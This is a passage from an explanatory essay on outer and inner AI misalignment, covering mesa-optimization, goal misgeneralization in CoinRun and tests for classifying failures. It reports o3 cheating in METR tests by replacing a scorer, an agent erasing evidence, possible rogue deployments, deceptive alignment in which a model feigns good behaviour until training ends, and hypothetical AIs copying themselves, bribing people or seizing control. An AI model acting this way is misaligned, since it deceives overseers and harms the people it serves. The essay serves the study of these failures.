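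Unlike the boat, which had no concept of a race, o3 often seemed to know what its users wanted. After o3 cheated on one task, METR asked it ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions were fine. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. When METR presented a task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts, although METR concedes that the scenario was contrived and that the model could probably tell. People who attempted METR's tasks also had a financial incentive to score well, and METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. However, people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and a few used them.

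*Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* compared five models in scenarios adapted partly from METR's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the five, was the judge. The paper found that o3 cheated by far the most, often after being told not to. Among Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated more than both the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer Claude Opus 4, so newer models do not always cheat more.

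Models have continued to cheat. In 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents at AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without any human knowing. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* recounts two incidents from METR's tests. An Anthropic agent exploited loopholes after its programmer had told it not to cheat or use workarounds. An OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software, then inserted code to erase the evidence. Two incidents cannot show whether cheating has become more or less common since o3.

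METR's scores played no part in o3's training, so o3 got no reward for cheating on these tests. METR treats the behaviour as evidence that o3 had learned to cheat earlier, on training tasks that presumably resembled METR's own and rewarded cheating. If so, the fault began in the specified goal, because the grader gave high scores to programs that cheated. But a model might also learn a general habit of pursuing high scores from training that never rewarded cheating, in which case the fault would lie in the trained system. One would need the training records to find out which happened. The answer matters beyond programming, because in some experiments models that learned to cheat on tests went on to misbehave more widely.

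### Several candidates for one goal

The boat had one score, shown on the screen, but a language model goes through several kinds of training, each with its own objective.

In pretraining, the first stage, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, and the pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts. A perfect predictor would continue a fraudulent email with more fraud, which hardly any developer of an assistant wants. If the pretraining loss were the specified goal, every language model would therefore be badly outer misaligned from the start. It seems better to treat pretraining as producing a model for later stages to train, first to imitate ideal responses and then with reinforcement learning.

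In reinforcement learning, the reward often comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict people's judgments. This makes "the specified goal" ambiguous. Suppose the subscription company's graders mark down false reassurance whenever they see it, but the reward model has learned to overrate a warm tone, and the assistant becomes warm and unreliable. If the specified goal is the graders' judgments, the goal was fine and something went wrong in training. If it is the reward model's output, the assistant did exactly what it was rewarded for. The second reading is more useful for deciding what to repair, because training used the reward model's scores to adjust the assistant's weights. On this reading, the fault is in the reward model, which is itself a trained system.

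A system prompt, the text that a developer puts in front of every conversation, does not change the model's weights. OpenAI used one as a stopgap on the Sunday after the GPT-4o update, and it reduced much of the sycophancy before the company replaced the model. That prompt played no part in training the model, so it is closer to an instruction than to a specified goal. But a company that builds its assistant on someone else's model may have no other way to specify what it wants. For that company, the prompt is the specified goal, and the finished product is the model and the prompt together.

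Written principles are the remaining candidate for the specified goal. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. If the Model Spec was GPT-4o's specified goal, the failure counts as inner misalignment, because the goal was right and the model didn't learn it. The same failure counts as outer misalignment if the weighted rewards were the specified goal, because the model learned what they favoured. OpenAI lists agreement with the Model Spec among the things it considers when choosing rewards, so the document had some influence on training, but other considerations could outweigh it. This is a reason to call the rewards the specified goal and the Model Spec a stated goal.

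### A code that no model had trained on

Microsoft drew attention to the same distinction, probably unintentionally, when it published the order of its plans. On September 14, 2026, it released a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. The draft prohibits Microsoft's own models from assisting a cyberattack, helping with weapons of mass destruction or resisting shutdown by authorised people. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, reports that models must also stay within the bounds that operators set, and that any other AI systems they delegate work to must observe limits at least as strict.

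Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, described the company's draft code of conduct for its AI as a constitution of sorts, but Microsoft had not yet used it to train any model. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that Microsoft first wanted six weeks of public feedback, including on how an AI should deal with someone in a sensitive state. "After that, it's going to be used to train the models that we build," Suleyman said. Microsoft plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

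The September draft was therefore an unfinished statement of what the developer wanted. If a Microsoft model had resisted shutdown that month, the draft would have been good evidence that the company disapproved. But since nobody had trained a model on it, it couldn't have helped establish whether training had rewarded the right thing.

Once Microsoft starts training on the code, someone will have to turn each rule into example responses or scores, perhaps by having another model grade outputs against the text. Some of the rule's meaning can get lost in that step. For example, one rule says models must make their reasoning visible. A grader can check that the written reasoning is clear and fits the action, but checking that it led to the action is much harder. Training may then reward explanations for being plausible, and the specified goal will be weaker than the stated one. The draft also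 counts any breach of the code as a failure. BNN Bloomberg explains that this responds to concerns that AI can go to dangerous lengths to accomplish a task. In training, that rule will work only to the extent that the grader notices breaches.

### Can any reward be right in every case?

Better graders would notice more, but a reader of the DeepMind safety team's post on risk models argued in a comment that no grader could ever notice enough, because any physical system that gives out rewards observes only part of the world. Any observation that fits good behaviour could also occur when things have gone badly, for example because the AI has faked what the grader sees or done damage out of its view.

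Suppose the company rewards the support assistant whenever the account record shows a cancellation. The assistant could cancel the subscription, or it could edit the record while the charges continue. The record looks the same in both cases, so R′ must be the same, but R is different. The company could also check bank statements, but those are observations too, and a sufficiently capable system might find a way to fake them. More checks would make faking harder, but the reward would still depend on observations. o3 faked an observation in this sense when it replaced the scorer with one that always reported success. Cohen and colleagues have built a risk model around an AI that tampers with its own reward.

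The argument proves only that R′ is wrong about some possible situation, not that the loss is above zero. If a real cancellation earns full marks, the system gains from faking one only if faking takes less effort or works more often. The system must also be able to produce the fake, and an assistant without permission to edit records can't do so by editing them. The commenter made a similar point by asking whether anyone had defined outer alignment relative to an AI's physical capabilities.

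Rohin Shah replied that he had no interest in solving outer alignment if that meant building a process that rewards good things and punishes bad ones in all possible situations, which he agreed was "far too stringent a requirement". He wanted instead to make sure that the reward signal captures everything the agent knows. In terms of the formula, the developer would compare R′ with the best judgment of R that someone could make using all the system's information, rather than with what actually happened.

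This changes the answer in some hard cases. Suppose an app store wrongly confirms a cancellation, and the assistant tells the customer it went through. The reward is higher than the customer's outcome warrants, but the assistant had no information revealing the mistake, so rewarding it does not teach it to deceive. If the assistant instead edits the record itself, it has information that the charges will continue, and a reward that does not reflect this information is faulty. Shah pointed to research on "eliciting latent knowledge", or methods for getting a model to report what it knows even when nobody can check.

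Shah's standard is easier to meet than perfection, but it assumes that the model has some knowledge to report. In the same discussion, one participant argued that training which rewards deceptive answers may produce habits that mislead people without the model ever working out that they do, much as people sometimes deceive themselves before they deceive others. Another participant replied that the model must still compute some reason to prefer the deceptive action. The first doubted this, because much of intelligence consists of ruling out options without considering them. A third observed that people who deceive themselves often give different answers when they have to bet, so the knowledge may be recoverable.

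METR sometimes got the knowledge just by asking o3 whether its plan followed the user's intention, but building that question into the reward would be risky. METR warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating also encourages cheating that the monitor misses, and it cites an OpenAI finding that such training can make models cheat in cleverer ways. It suggests using the monitor to find the loophole and then repairing the scoring function, without punishing the model. A reward that depended on the model's own answers would have the same problem. If o3 had lost points each time it admitted that a plan went against the user's intention, it could have learned either to stop cheating or to claim that its plan followed the user's intention when it didn't.

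## When the trained system is the problem

A model can pursue the wrong goal even if the specified goal is right, which is one possible explanation of o3's cheating in METR's tests. This is called inner misalignment, and researchers define it in two ways. Under the structural definition, the network itself searches for actions that serve some objective, and that objective differs from the one it was scored on in training. The behavioural definition depends only on what the system does in new situations.

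### An optimizer that produces an optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the structural account. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A route planner that compares journeys and picks the fastest is an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching. A system can therefore do something well without having it as an objective.

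Training is also an optimizer, since it searches for network weights that score well. Many of the networks it finds, such as those that label photographs, do no searching themselves. But a network might learn to predict the results of several plans and choose the best, because that is a good way to do its task. Training would then have produced a second optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and such a network a mesa-optimizer, after a Greek word for "below". The base objective is the specified goal, which training uses to score networks. The mesa-objective is the criterion the network uses to score plans, and no programmer chooses it.

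The paper summarises the relationship in a formula:

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, π for a policy, and E for an average over situations. The first part describes training, which chooses the weights whose policy does best on O_base. The second part describes the network, which follows the policy that does best on its own objective, O_mesa. O_mesa affects the choice of weights only through the resulting policy, so training can't distinguish between two mesa-objectives that produce the same behaviour.

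For example, the goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in mazes where every door is red, but lead to different places in a maze with blue doors and other red objects.

### Useful stand-ins

Hubinger and colleagues use a cleaning robot to explain how a system can score well at cleaning while pursuing an objective other than cleanliness. Suppose the robot's mesa-objective is the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. Sweeping cleans the floor as a side effect, so the robot scores well in training. If it later finds a way to scatter the dust back onto the floor, it will do so and sweep again. Or suppose its mesa-objective is the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, it cleans the floor as a means of collecting dust, because that is where dust is easiest to collect. In a house with potted plants, the soil may be easier to collect. Both are cases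 of proxy alignment, where a mesa-optimizer pursues a stand-in that was correlated with the base objective during training.

The paper also describes a robot whose objective is to reduce the amount of stuff in existence. It cleans only because it mistakenly believes that removing dirt destroys it. The robot would stop behaving well if it understood the world better, so making it more capable would make its behaviour worse.

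Training may favour proxies because they save work. A network that pursued the base objective directly would have to work out what advances it in each situation, while one with a ready-made proxy could spend that effort on better plans. Hubinger and colleagues compared this with evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes but gave them a dislike of pain. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Proxies can also be simpler to represent, because far more objectives fit the training data than match the base objective everywhere, and some of them are probably simpler than any exact match. The researchers did not expect the comparison with evolution to hold up under close scrutiny, and they had no complete theory of when training would produce a proxy.

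Training may produce the wrong objective even when the data could identify the right one. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and that the agent earns reward when the lamp comes on. The timing of the reward shows that it is for the light. But an agent whose objective is pressing buttons will press just as often as one whose objective is light, so both will earn the same reward in training.

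### Behaving well until training ends

Varied training should expose many proxies, and with enough of it, the network may represent the base objective in full. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the base objective may then become the network's own objective, or it may become part of the network's model of the world while the network's objective stays different. The second possibility allows deceptive alignment, where the network acts as if it had the base objective because doing so helps it pursue another one later.

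They illustrate it with an agent that starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, at the top left, in as few steps as possible, but the agent's mesa-objective is to reach corner B, at the top right. The agent will run five times. Training stops after the first two runs, but if the agent makes a wrong move in either of them, training replaces its objective with the base objective. The agent knows all of this, and its objective covers all five runs.

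If the agent heads for B straight away, it gets there once. Training then changes it, and it goes to A from then on. If it goes to A twice, training leaves it alone, and it can go to B in the last three runs. The agent therefore does best on its own objective by first scoring perfectly on the base objective. This advantage depends on how long the agent runs after training. With only one run left, it would reach B once either way.

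According to Hubinger and colleagues, deceptive alignment requires three conditions. First, the mesa-optimizer's objective must extend across updates to its weights. An agent whose objective covered only the current run would pursue it immediately. Second, the mesa-optimizer must be able to model that training selects it for some base objective, and have some idea what that objective is. Otherwise, it would have no reason to postpone pursuing its own objective. Third, it must expect the threat of modification to end, either because training ends or because of something it does. Otherwise, it would never gain anything by holding back.

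The second condition looks easiest for a language model to meet, because its training data contains so much about machine learning. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, asked an early version of GPT-4 questions about topics such as its architecture and training, and it answered 85 per cent correctly. The third condition requires only an expectation, which may be false, and a model could form it from text describing how developers train models before releasing them.

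The first condition is less certain to hold. Hubinger and colleagues say it isn't clear when training would encourage objectives that extend across updates, and think this is most likely when the task itself requires planning across episodes. Ngo and colleagues give another reason to expect such objectives. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and "follow instructions" may be simpler to represent than "follow instructions up to a particular time step". They cite InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned to follow instructions in English and also followed them in French. This is evidence that a learned goal can spread to other languages, but only weak evidence about whether a goal will spread beyond the current conversation.

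Ngo and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to behave well until a certain date and badly afterwards. In the largest models, this behaviour often survived safety training. Because the researchers deliberately trained the models to do this, the experiment tests whether deception would last, not whether training would produce it without anyone intending it.

### Goal misgeneralization

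The behavioural definition can be applied without looking inside the network. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) produced what they believed were the first explicit demonstrations of agents that keep their abilities in a new environment but pursue the wrong objective. They first called these objective robustness failures, and later adopted the term "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and colleagues.

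Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, write the definition in two lines. Let R′ again be what training rewards, and let G be some other goal. Write π for the policy the agent learned, and π(R′) and π(G) for the policies that do best on each goal. The agent's goal has misgeneralized if there is a G such that

in training: π ≈ π(G) ≈ π(R′)

in the new situations: π ≈ π(G), but π is not close to π(R′)

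So the agent behaves throughout as if it were pursuing G, and during training this looks the same as pursuing R′.

Without some limit on what counts as G, the definition would cover every failure, because any object, even a bottle cap, achieves the goal of behaving as it does. Koch and colleagues therefore count something as an agent's goal only if it helps to predict what the agent will do. They made this precise in a later version of the paper by comparing two explanations of an agent's movements, one that it is heading for a goal and the other that it is a "device" following a fixed table of responses. In a small grid test, the probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for an agent that reliably went to the wrong place and 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and wandered at random when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

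Shah and colleagues drop the restriction to reinforcement learning but require that the model be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to do the task well. In one of their examples, they gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model, ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. When prompted to evaluate 6+2, which has no unknowns, Gopher output "What's 6?" before giving the answer. It behaved as if the goal were to ask the user at least one question, and this behavior doesn't require a hidden search over plans.

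### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun, the standard example of goal misgeneralization, is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to collect a coin. Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. Only the coin earned reward, and in training it was always at the far right. They tested the agent on levels with the coin placed at random somewhere the agent could reach. The agent still dodged monsters and ran to the right-hand end, but generally ignored the coin unless it ran into it on the way.

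Armstrong and colleagues repeated the training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, while a blind policy that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected it in 55.50 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small advantage plausibly came from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. Shah and colleagues got a similar result by making the coin invisible, which left their agent's reward almost unchanged. The coin's position seems to have had hardly any influence on where the agents went.

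The failure became less common when the coin moved around in training. Koch and colleagues trained more agents with the coin in a random place in 2, 3, 6 or 11 per cent of levels, and the agents ran past the coin to the end less often as the percentage rose. One reader of the results noticed that 2 per cent cut these failures to about a third, but more agents died or got stuck. Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level, and their agent learned to collect it anywhere in the level.

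Armstrong and colleagues instead had an agent explore 50 of the new levels without reward. The agent produced two hypotheses about what training had rewarded: reaching the end or getting the coin. A person could then identify the right one by choosing between two pictures. After further practice based on that choice, the agent collected the coin in 71.70 per cent of test levels. The algorithm is proprietary, so the result is hard for others to check.

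The agent's network had also learned more than one wrong goal. Its actor output, which chose moves, had learned to move right, while its critic output, which estimated future reward to help train the actor, had learned to assign high value to reaching the wall at the end of the level. Koch and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level, while a visible coin made no discernible difference. When they let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, where the coin usually was in training, but the actor ran straight through all 114 times it got there.

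### Wrong goals and plain incompetence

An agent may also score badly in a new environment because it can't act competently there. Shah and colleagues compared the two kinds of failure in a simulated world where an agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it could follow an expert bot. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it became incompetent and got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and kept losing points, even though it could observe its own reward. It scored much worse than an agent moving at random, which would usually have ended with a reward of 0 or 1.

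Measuring how well an agent does on the suspected wrong goal can help to distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of capability. In Keys and Chests, an environment used by Koch and colleagues, an agent needs a key to open each chest and earns reward only for opening chests. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When they reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, and sometimes tried to collect the keys displayed in its own inventory. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scored agents on proxy goals of this kind, which they were never trained to pursue, in several environments, including a version of Keys and Chests. Its results suggest that agents which did badly on the real goal were still capable enough to pursue the proxy.

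This difference matters for risk models because making a system more capable, the usual fix for incompetence, can make a wrong goal more dangerous. Ngo and colleagues describe a system that plans by predicting the outcomes of its actions and then scoring those outcomes. Better predictions help if poor predictions are the problem, but if the scores are wrong, they make the system better at planning for the wrong thing.

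Shah and colleagues build a risk model on this. In it, a company trains an AI to write software and rewards it for code that programmers prefer. The AI's actual goal is to get people to click the "merge" button that accepts its code. For a long time, the best way to do this is to write useful code. As the AI learns more about the world, it finds a better way. It secretly copies itself onto other computers, steals billions of dollars and bribes people to click. Shah and colleagues think the story is quite implausible as written, but know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

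### What a goal inside a network would be

The AI in this story seems to have a goal, but finding it in the network requires knowing what to look for. Richard Ngo's post *Outer vs inner misalignment* gives a cognitive definition of goals, alongside behavioural and causal ones. Under the cognitive definition, a goal is an internal representation of some feature of outcomes, stored in the network's weights, that correlates strongly with the policy's estimates of how valuable different outcomes are. Suppose the support assistant's value estimates rise when it expects a customer to be pleased. If they also rise when it expects a problem to be solved, but only because solved problems please customers, then pleasing customers is a final goal and solving problems is an instrumental one. A policy is misaligned, in this sense, when its final goals correlate poorly with human preferences.

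Researchers have found representations of roughly the right kind. Ngo cites a DeepMind agent that played the video game Quake III. One of its neurons became active when somebody took the agent's flag, and another when a teammate held a flag. Ngo thinks it would be very strange if such representations didn't somehow track which outcome was better, but concedes that nobody knew exactly how they influenced the agent's behaviour.

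In CoinRun, the critic's value estimates rose near the wall, but the actor chose the moves and may not have calculated any values. The actor could therefore be a clear example of a wrong goal under the behavioural definition, yet have no goal under the cognitive one. Ngo accepts that policies without goals are neither aligned nor misaligned under the cognitive definition.

Ngo gives three reasons to expect highly capable policies to have strong inductive biases towards misaligned goals. First, policies with a wide range of misaligned final goals could earn as much training reward as aligned ones by acting deceptively. Second, a policy that does well on many tasks could generalize its goals to very unfamiliar tasks in many ways, and developers would have little control over which way it learned. Third, even a small difference between a policy's final goals and human preferences could lead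 it to seek power in ways that people don't want.

The first reason depends on the conditions for deceptive alignment, including the uncertain condition about objectives that outlast an update. The second implies that developers can't steer the outcome, which is worrying only if many possible extensions are bad. The third concerns how much damage a slightly wrong goal would do. It would make an exact match more important, but it doesn't by itself make training less likely to produce one.

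### Do trained networks have unified goals?

All of this may overstate how orderly networks are. A trained network could be a collection of habits that respond to different situations, with no single objective. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues assume that a network which searches will have a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. The CoinRun network is a small example of disunity, because its two outputs favoured different things.

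*Institutional AI* (2026) cites tests in which larger language models had more coherent preferences. Their preferences were more likely to be transitive, meaning that if they preferred A to B and B to C, they also preferred A to C. Their choices also better fitted a mathematical model that gives each outcome a numerical value. The paper also cites tests by Seror in which at least one model from each major provider behaved as if it followed stable moral principles.

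*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that such preferences, measured across a range of recent language models, did not become incentives that guided behaviour. The paper left out the newest frontier models because of their cost, and it acknowledges that models could act on their preferences in other environments, or on preferences it didn't measure.

These findings can both be true, because a model might rank outcomes consistently when asked but do nothing to bring about the ones it ranks highest. For risk models, its actions matter more than its rankings. The gap between the two is therefore evidence, at least for the models tested, against assuming that a language model with consistent preferences must be pursuing them. It is weaker evidence about models trained for long tasks, where planning helps.

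Ngo and colleagues instead rely on a forecast that networks will plan towards goals of their own much more often, because such planning makes good use of limited data. They leave open how far existing networks do this. Their argument also covers networks with several goals, such as one that has learned both to be honest and to make as much money as possible. If its concept of honesty differs even slightly from ours and it searches through enough ways of making money, it will probably find some that are honest by its standard but not by ours.

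### Five reasons for inner misalignment

*A misalignment taxonomy* sorts inner misalignment by what caused it, and leaves aside what the system ends up pursuing. Its five kinds can overlap.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precocious | Partway through training, a model with a misaligned goal recognises the mismatch and protects its goal from correction | A half-trained assistant whose goal is to keep customers chatting gives short answers until training ends |
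| Perfect-correlate | The model's goal rests on something that always accompanied the objective in training | A model pursues the output of one particular Python file, not the reward function that the file implements |
| Gradient | The method of updating the weights is biased and pushes the model towards something other than the objective | Reinforcement learning produces agents that judge actions only by what they cause, when another way of deciding might serve the objective better |
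| Overfit | Capabilities carry over to new situations, but goals don't, for ordinary reasons | A rare error message makes a polite assistant hostile |
| Underfit | The model falls short of the objective even in training | An assistant already turns hostile in some long training conversations, and nobody checks |

Precocious misalignment resembles deceptive alignment, but the post gives it a separate name because pretending to be aligned is only one way for a model to protect a goal. The model could also avoid trying certain actions so that training never reinforces them. The post suggests addressing overfit misalignment with more training examples and perhaps a smaller model, and underfit misalignment with a larger model and longer training.

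CoinRun fits best under perfect-correlate misalignment, since the coin was always at the end of the level in training. The agent needed levels with the coin somewhere else. More levels of the same kind would not have helped, because it had already played 100,000 of them.

The Python file in the table is a case of reward tampering, which other sources classify differently. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that one can see tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralization. Ngo's post puts it in a third category, separate from outer and inner misalignment.

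The gradient category caused the most disagreement. A commenter on the taxonomy said it was definitely a type of outer misalignment, presumably because the developer chose the faulty training method. The commenter also proposed adding "optimization failure" to the inner kinds, for cases where the examples and the reward are good but adjusting the weights introduces a misaligned bias. This proposed category is hard to distinguish from gradient misalignment.

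The author replied that if a biased training method counts as a specification mistake, any inner misalignment could count as one too, because the developer could always have specified a better way of training. The author therefore thought it more useful to ask whether the objective differs from the developer's intention or the AI differs from the objective. By that test, gradient misalignment is inner, because the reward function may be exactly what the developer wanted. Kenton and colleagues, who include the training algorithm in the design specification, would have to call it outer.

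## Three tests for telling outer from inner misalignment

Specialists disagree even about cases that are easier than gradient misalignment. In January 2023, Rohin Shah published a short quiz that he had given some months earlier to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. Respondents had to say whether each of two scenarios was outer misalignment, inner misalignment or not clearly either.

In the plain scenario, a company trains an AI to write pull requests, proposed code changes that other programmers review before merging. The AI earns reward when the reviewers find its code useful and merge it, and they always judge correctly during training. After deployment, the AI builds farms where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that add useless print statements. The deceptive scenario is the same, except that the AI noticed it was in training and wrote useful code to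 make people think it was helpful, while already planning to take over the world.

Most of the researchers called the plain scenario outer misalignment, and almost all of them called the deceptive one inner misalignment. These answers are inconsistent, because the deceptive scenario is the plain one with more detail. The plain scenario leaves open whether the AI was deceiving its reviewers. If deception would make the failure inner, the plain scenario should be either inner or unclear.

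The researchers might have relied on probabilities. Someone who thinks an AI that builds such farms has almost certainly not been deceptive in training can call the plain scenario outer and still call the deceptive one inner. One commenter said this was roughly how they had reasoned. Shah doubted that it explained the poll, because he expected most people to find the deceptive scenario reasonably likely once they knew about the farms. He suggested that people may say "outer" when a scenario describes the training process and "inner" when it describes the model's thinking. That would predict the answers, but it doesn't work for sorting failures, since most of them involve both.

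The poll was small and recorded quick reactions. Shah noted that people changed their minds soon after they began discussing the scenarios, and he was much less confident that researchers would be confused if they had time to think. They could then choose from at least three tests.

### Comparing objectives

The most direct test compares the specified goal with what the system does in a new situation. In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Richard Ngo applies it to policies that behave competently but undesirably after training. The misalignment is outer if the original reward function would give the behaviour a high score, and inner if it would give a low one.

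To apply this to the farms, we have to know how the reward function would score a pull request merged by a prisoner. If the specified goal was "a programmer merges the code", the farms score extremely well and the failure is outer. If it was "the code is useful, as judged by a programmer", they score badly and the failure is inner. Both descriptions fit every reward the AI received in training, so choosing between them means deciding what reward the company would have given in a situation that never arose. CoinRun hardly raises this problem, because its reward is code that anyone can run on a new level.

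A commenter replied to Shah that developers often know what reward they would have given, since they can run the reward function or ask the graders. The commenter's own objection, which Shah accepted, was that a reward nobody gave had no effect on the network's weights. Suppose two companies train identical AIs on identical data, and differ only in how they would have scored code merged by prisoners. The trained systems are the same and build the same farms, but one company has an outer misalignment problem and the other an inner one.

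Another reader traced the confusion to narrow tasks. If an AI trained to write code imprisons people, some will call the failure outer because they think the reward function should have penalized imprisonment. Others will call it inner because they think the reward only has to cover code, and they expect the rest of the training process to produce an AI that doesn't imprison anyone. The reader suggested deciding beforehand which responsibilities belong to the reward function and which to the training process. People's answers would then be consistent, but they would depend partly on a convention.

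### Judging the feedback

The generalization-based test uses only the feedback that the system actually received. The misalignment is outer if that feedback was bad, and inner if the feedback was good but the system behaved badly in new situations. The test doesn't require anyone to imagine how a reviewer would score the farms. It still involves some counterfactuals, but they are about other actions in situations that did come up, such as whether reviewers would have rewarded the AI for leaving out a feature that created a security hole.

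The result depends heavily on what "good feedback" means. If it means rewarding good outputs and not rewarding bad ones, both of Shah's scenarios are inner misalignment, because the reviewers merged only useful code. If it also requires that the system produce good outputs for good reasons, the deceptive scenario becomes outer misalignment, because the reviewers rewarded code that the AI wrote to fool them. The plain scenario becomes unclear, because it doesn't give the AI's reasons. Shah mentions another possible standard for formally defined tasks, under which graders must notice every flaw that someone could demonstrate to a checker with limited computing time.

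Shah prefers this test to comparing objectives because developers can use its result to decide whether to fix the grading or the generalization. Under the objective-based test, a failure may count as outer because the reward function is wrong about situations that never came up in training, even though correcting it for those situations would produce the same AI.

One commenter objected that a superintelligent AI might cause a catastrophe during training, even with good feedback and no unfamiliar situations. Shah answered that we can pick the moment the AI begins to carry out its plan, and treat everything before it as training and everything after as the test. He admitted that "generalization" would be misleading if the later situations were identical to the earlier ones, but he didn't expect them to be.

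It can also be hard to tell whether feedback is good by inspecting it. Introducing a podcast interview with the researcher Owain Evans, Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026) describes a model that became misaligned after training on data that would have passed a very thorough safety audit.

### Looking for the main cause

Many failures involve both slightly wrong rewards and bad generalization. Ngo's root-cause test sorts them by whether incorrect training rewards or inductive biases were primarily responsible. Ngo calls this classification rough, because rewards and biases both contribute to everything a policy does. To make it more precise, Ngo suggests measuring how much developers would have had to change the training rewards to prevent the misbehaviour. The misalignment is clearly outer if correcting a few training examples would have been enough, and clearly inner if the inductive bias towards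 misbehaviour was so strong that changing the rewards would hardly have helped. Ngo expects more outer failures in situations close to those in training, and more inner failures in very different ones.

Under this test, an inner failure can become an outer one as methods improve. Rewards currently depend on what a policy does, but speculative proposals would make them depend on activity inside the network as well. If those work, developers will be able to prevent some failures by penalising the right internal activity, and those failures will count as outer. Ngo considers this an advantage of the definition, because a failure that developers can trace to a missing penalty is easier to fix.

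Both of Shah's scenarios count as inner misalignment if the test is whether any rewards were incorrect, because none were. It is harder to say how much the rewards would have had to change. In the plain scenario, extra reward for accepting a reviewer's refusal might have prevented the farms, but there isn't enough detail to tell. In the deceptive scenario, new rewards would probably have done little once the AI was playing along, because it could have played along with those too. They might have worked earlier, before the AI had a plan to protect.

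| Test | Version | Plain scenario | Deceptive scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective-based | The goal is "a programmer merges the code" | Outer | Outer |
| Objective-based | The goal is "a programmer judges the code useful" | Inner | Inner |
| Generalization-based | Good feedback rewards only good outputs | Inner | Inner |
| Generalization-based | Good feedback rewards only good outputs with good reasons | Unclear | Outer |
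| Root-cause | Were incorrect rewards the main cause? | Inner | Inner |
| Root-cause | How much would the rewards have had to change? | Unclear | Unclear, but inner if the AI was already playing along |

None of these versions gives the majority's pair of answers, outer for the plain scenario and inner for the deceptive one.

Developers can run parts of the root-cause test on real models. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) presents a method for tracing a language model's harmful answers to the training examples behind them. The researchers mixed harmful examples into the data for a final round of training, then ranked the data by how strongly each example seemed to influence a given harmful answer. Their method picked out the harmful examples with nearly 100 per cent precision. Most rival methods did badly because the measure they relied on varied greatly with the length of the text. The researchers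 knew there were harmful examples to find, however, and the method would be harder to judge on a model whose training data all looked fine. Finding a suspicious example also doesn't prove that the model would have behaved well without it.

### Twenty bad grades

An example with invented numbers shows how much the tests' results can differ. Suppose the support assistant learned from 10,000 graded conversations, and the graders wrongly rewarded 20 in which it told customers it had done something it hadn't. It works well at the subscription company, but when another business adopts it, it gives customers there false reassurance in 30 per cent of conversations.

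To apply the objective-based test, the developers could show the new conversations to the original graders. If the graders marked them down, the misalignment would be inner. Under a strict version of the feedback test, the misalignment is outer because 20 of the rewards were wrong. Under a looser version, an error rate of 0.2 per cent might be acceptable, and the misalignment would be inner again. Shah sees no obvious threshold for how many bad grades should make a failure count as outer.

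For the root-cause test, the developers retrain the assistant without the 20 conversations and change nothing else. If false reassurance at the new business falls from 30 per cent to 2 per cent, the bad grades caused most of it, and the misalignment is outer. If it falls only to 28 per cent, the bad grades caused very little of it, and the misalignment is inner. Because chance affects training, the developers should repeat the experiment with different starting weights. They should also try removing 20 correctly graded conversations instead, for comparison.

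The strict feedback test gives the same result however the retraining turns out. If the developers relied on it in the 28 per cent case, they might pay for better graders and still have an assistant that misled customers almost as often as before.

Retraining can also point to two causes. Suppose that removing the bad grades reduces false reassurance to 2 per cent, but that keeping them and adding 500 conversations from other kinds of business reduces it to 3 per cent. The bad grades and the narrow training data each did so much damage only because of the other. Shah's main complaint about the root-cause test is that there is often no single root cause. The developers can choose the cheaper remedy, but anyone classifying the failure as outer or inner misalignment has no good reason to choose one cause over the other.

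Applying the root-cause test to a risk model requires theory or experiments with less dangerous systems, because nobody will be able to retrain an AI and compare the results after it has taken over the world.

### Systems that keep learning

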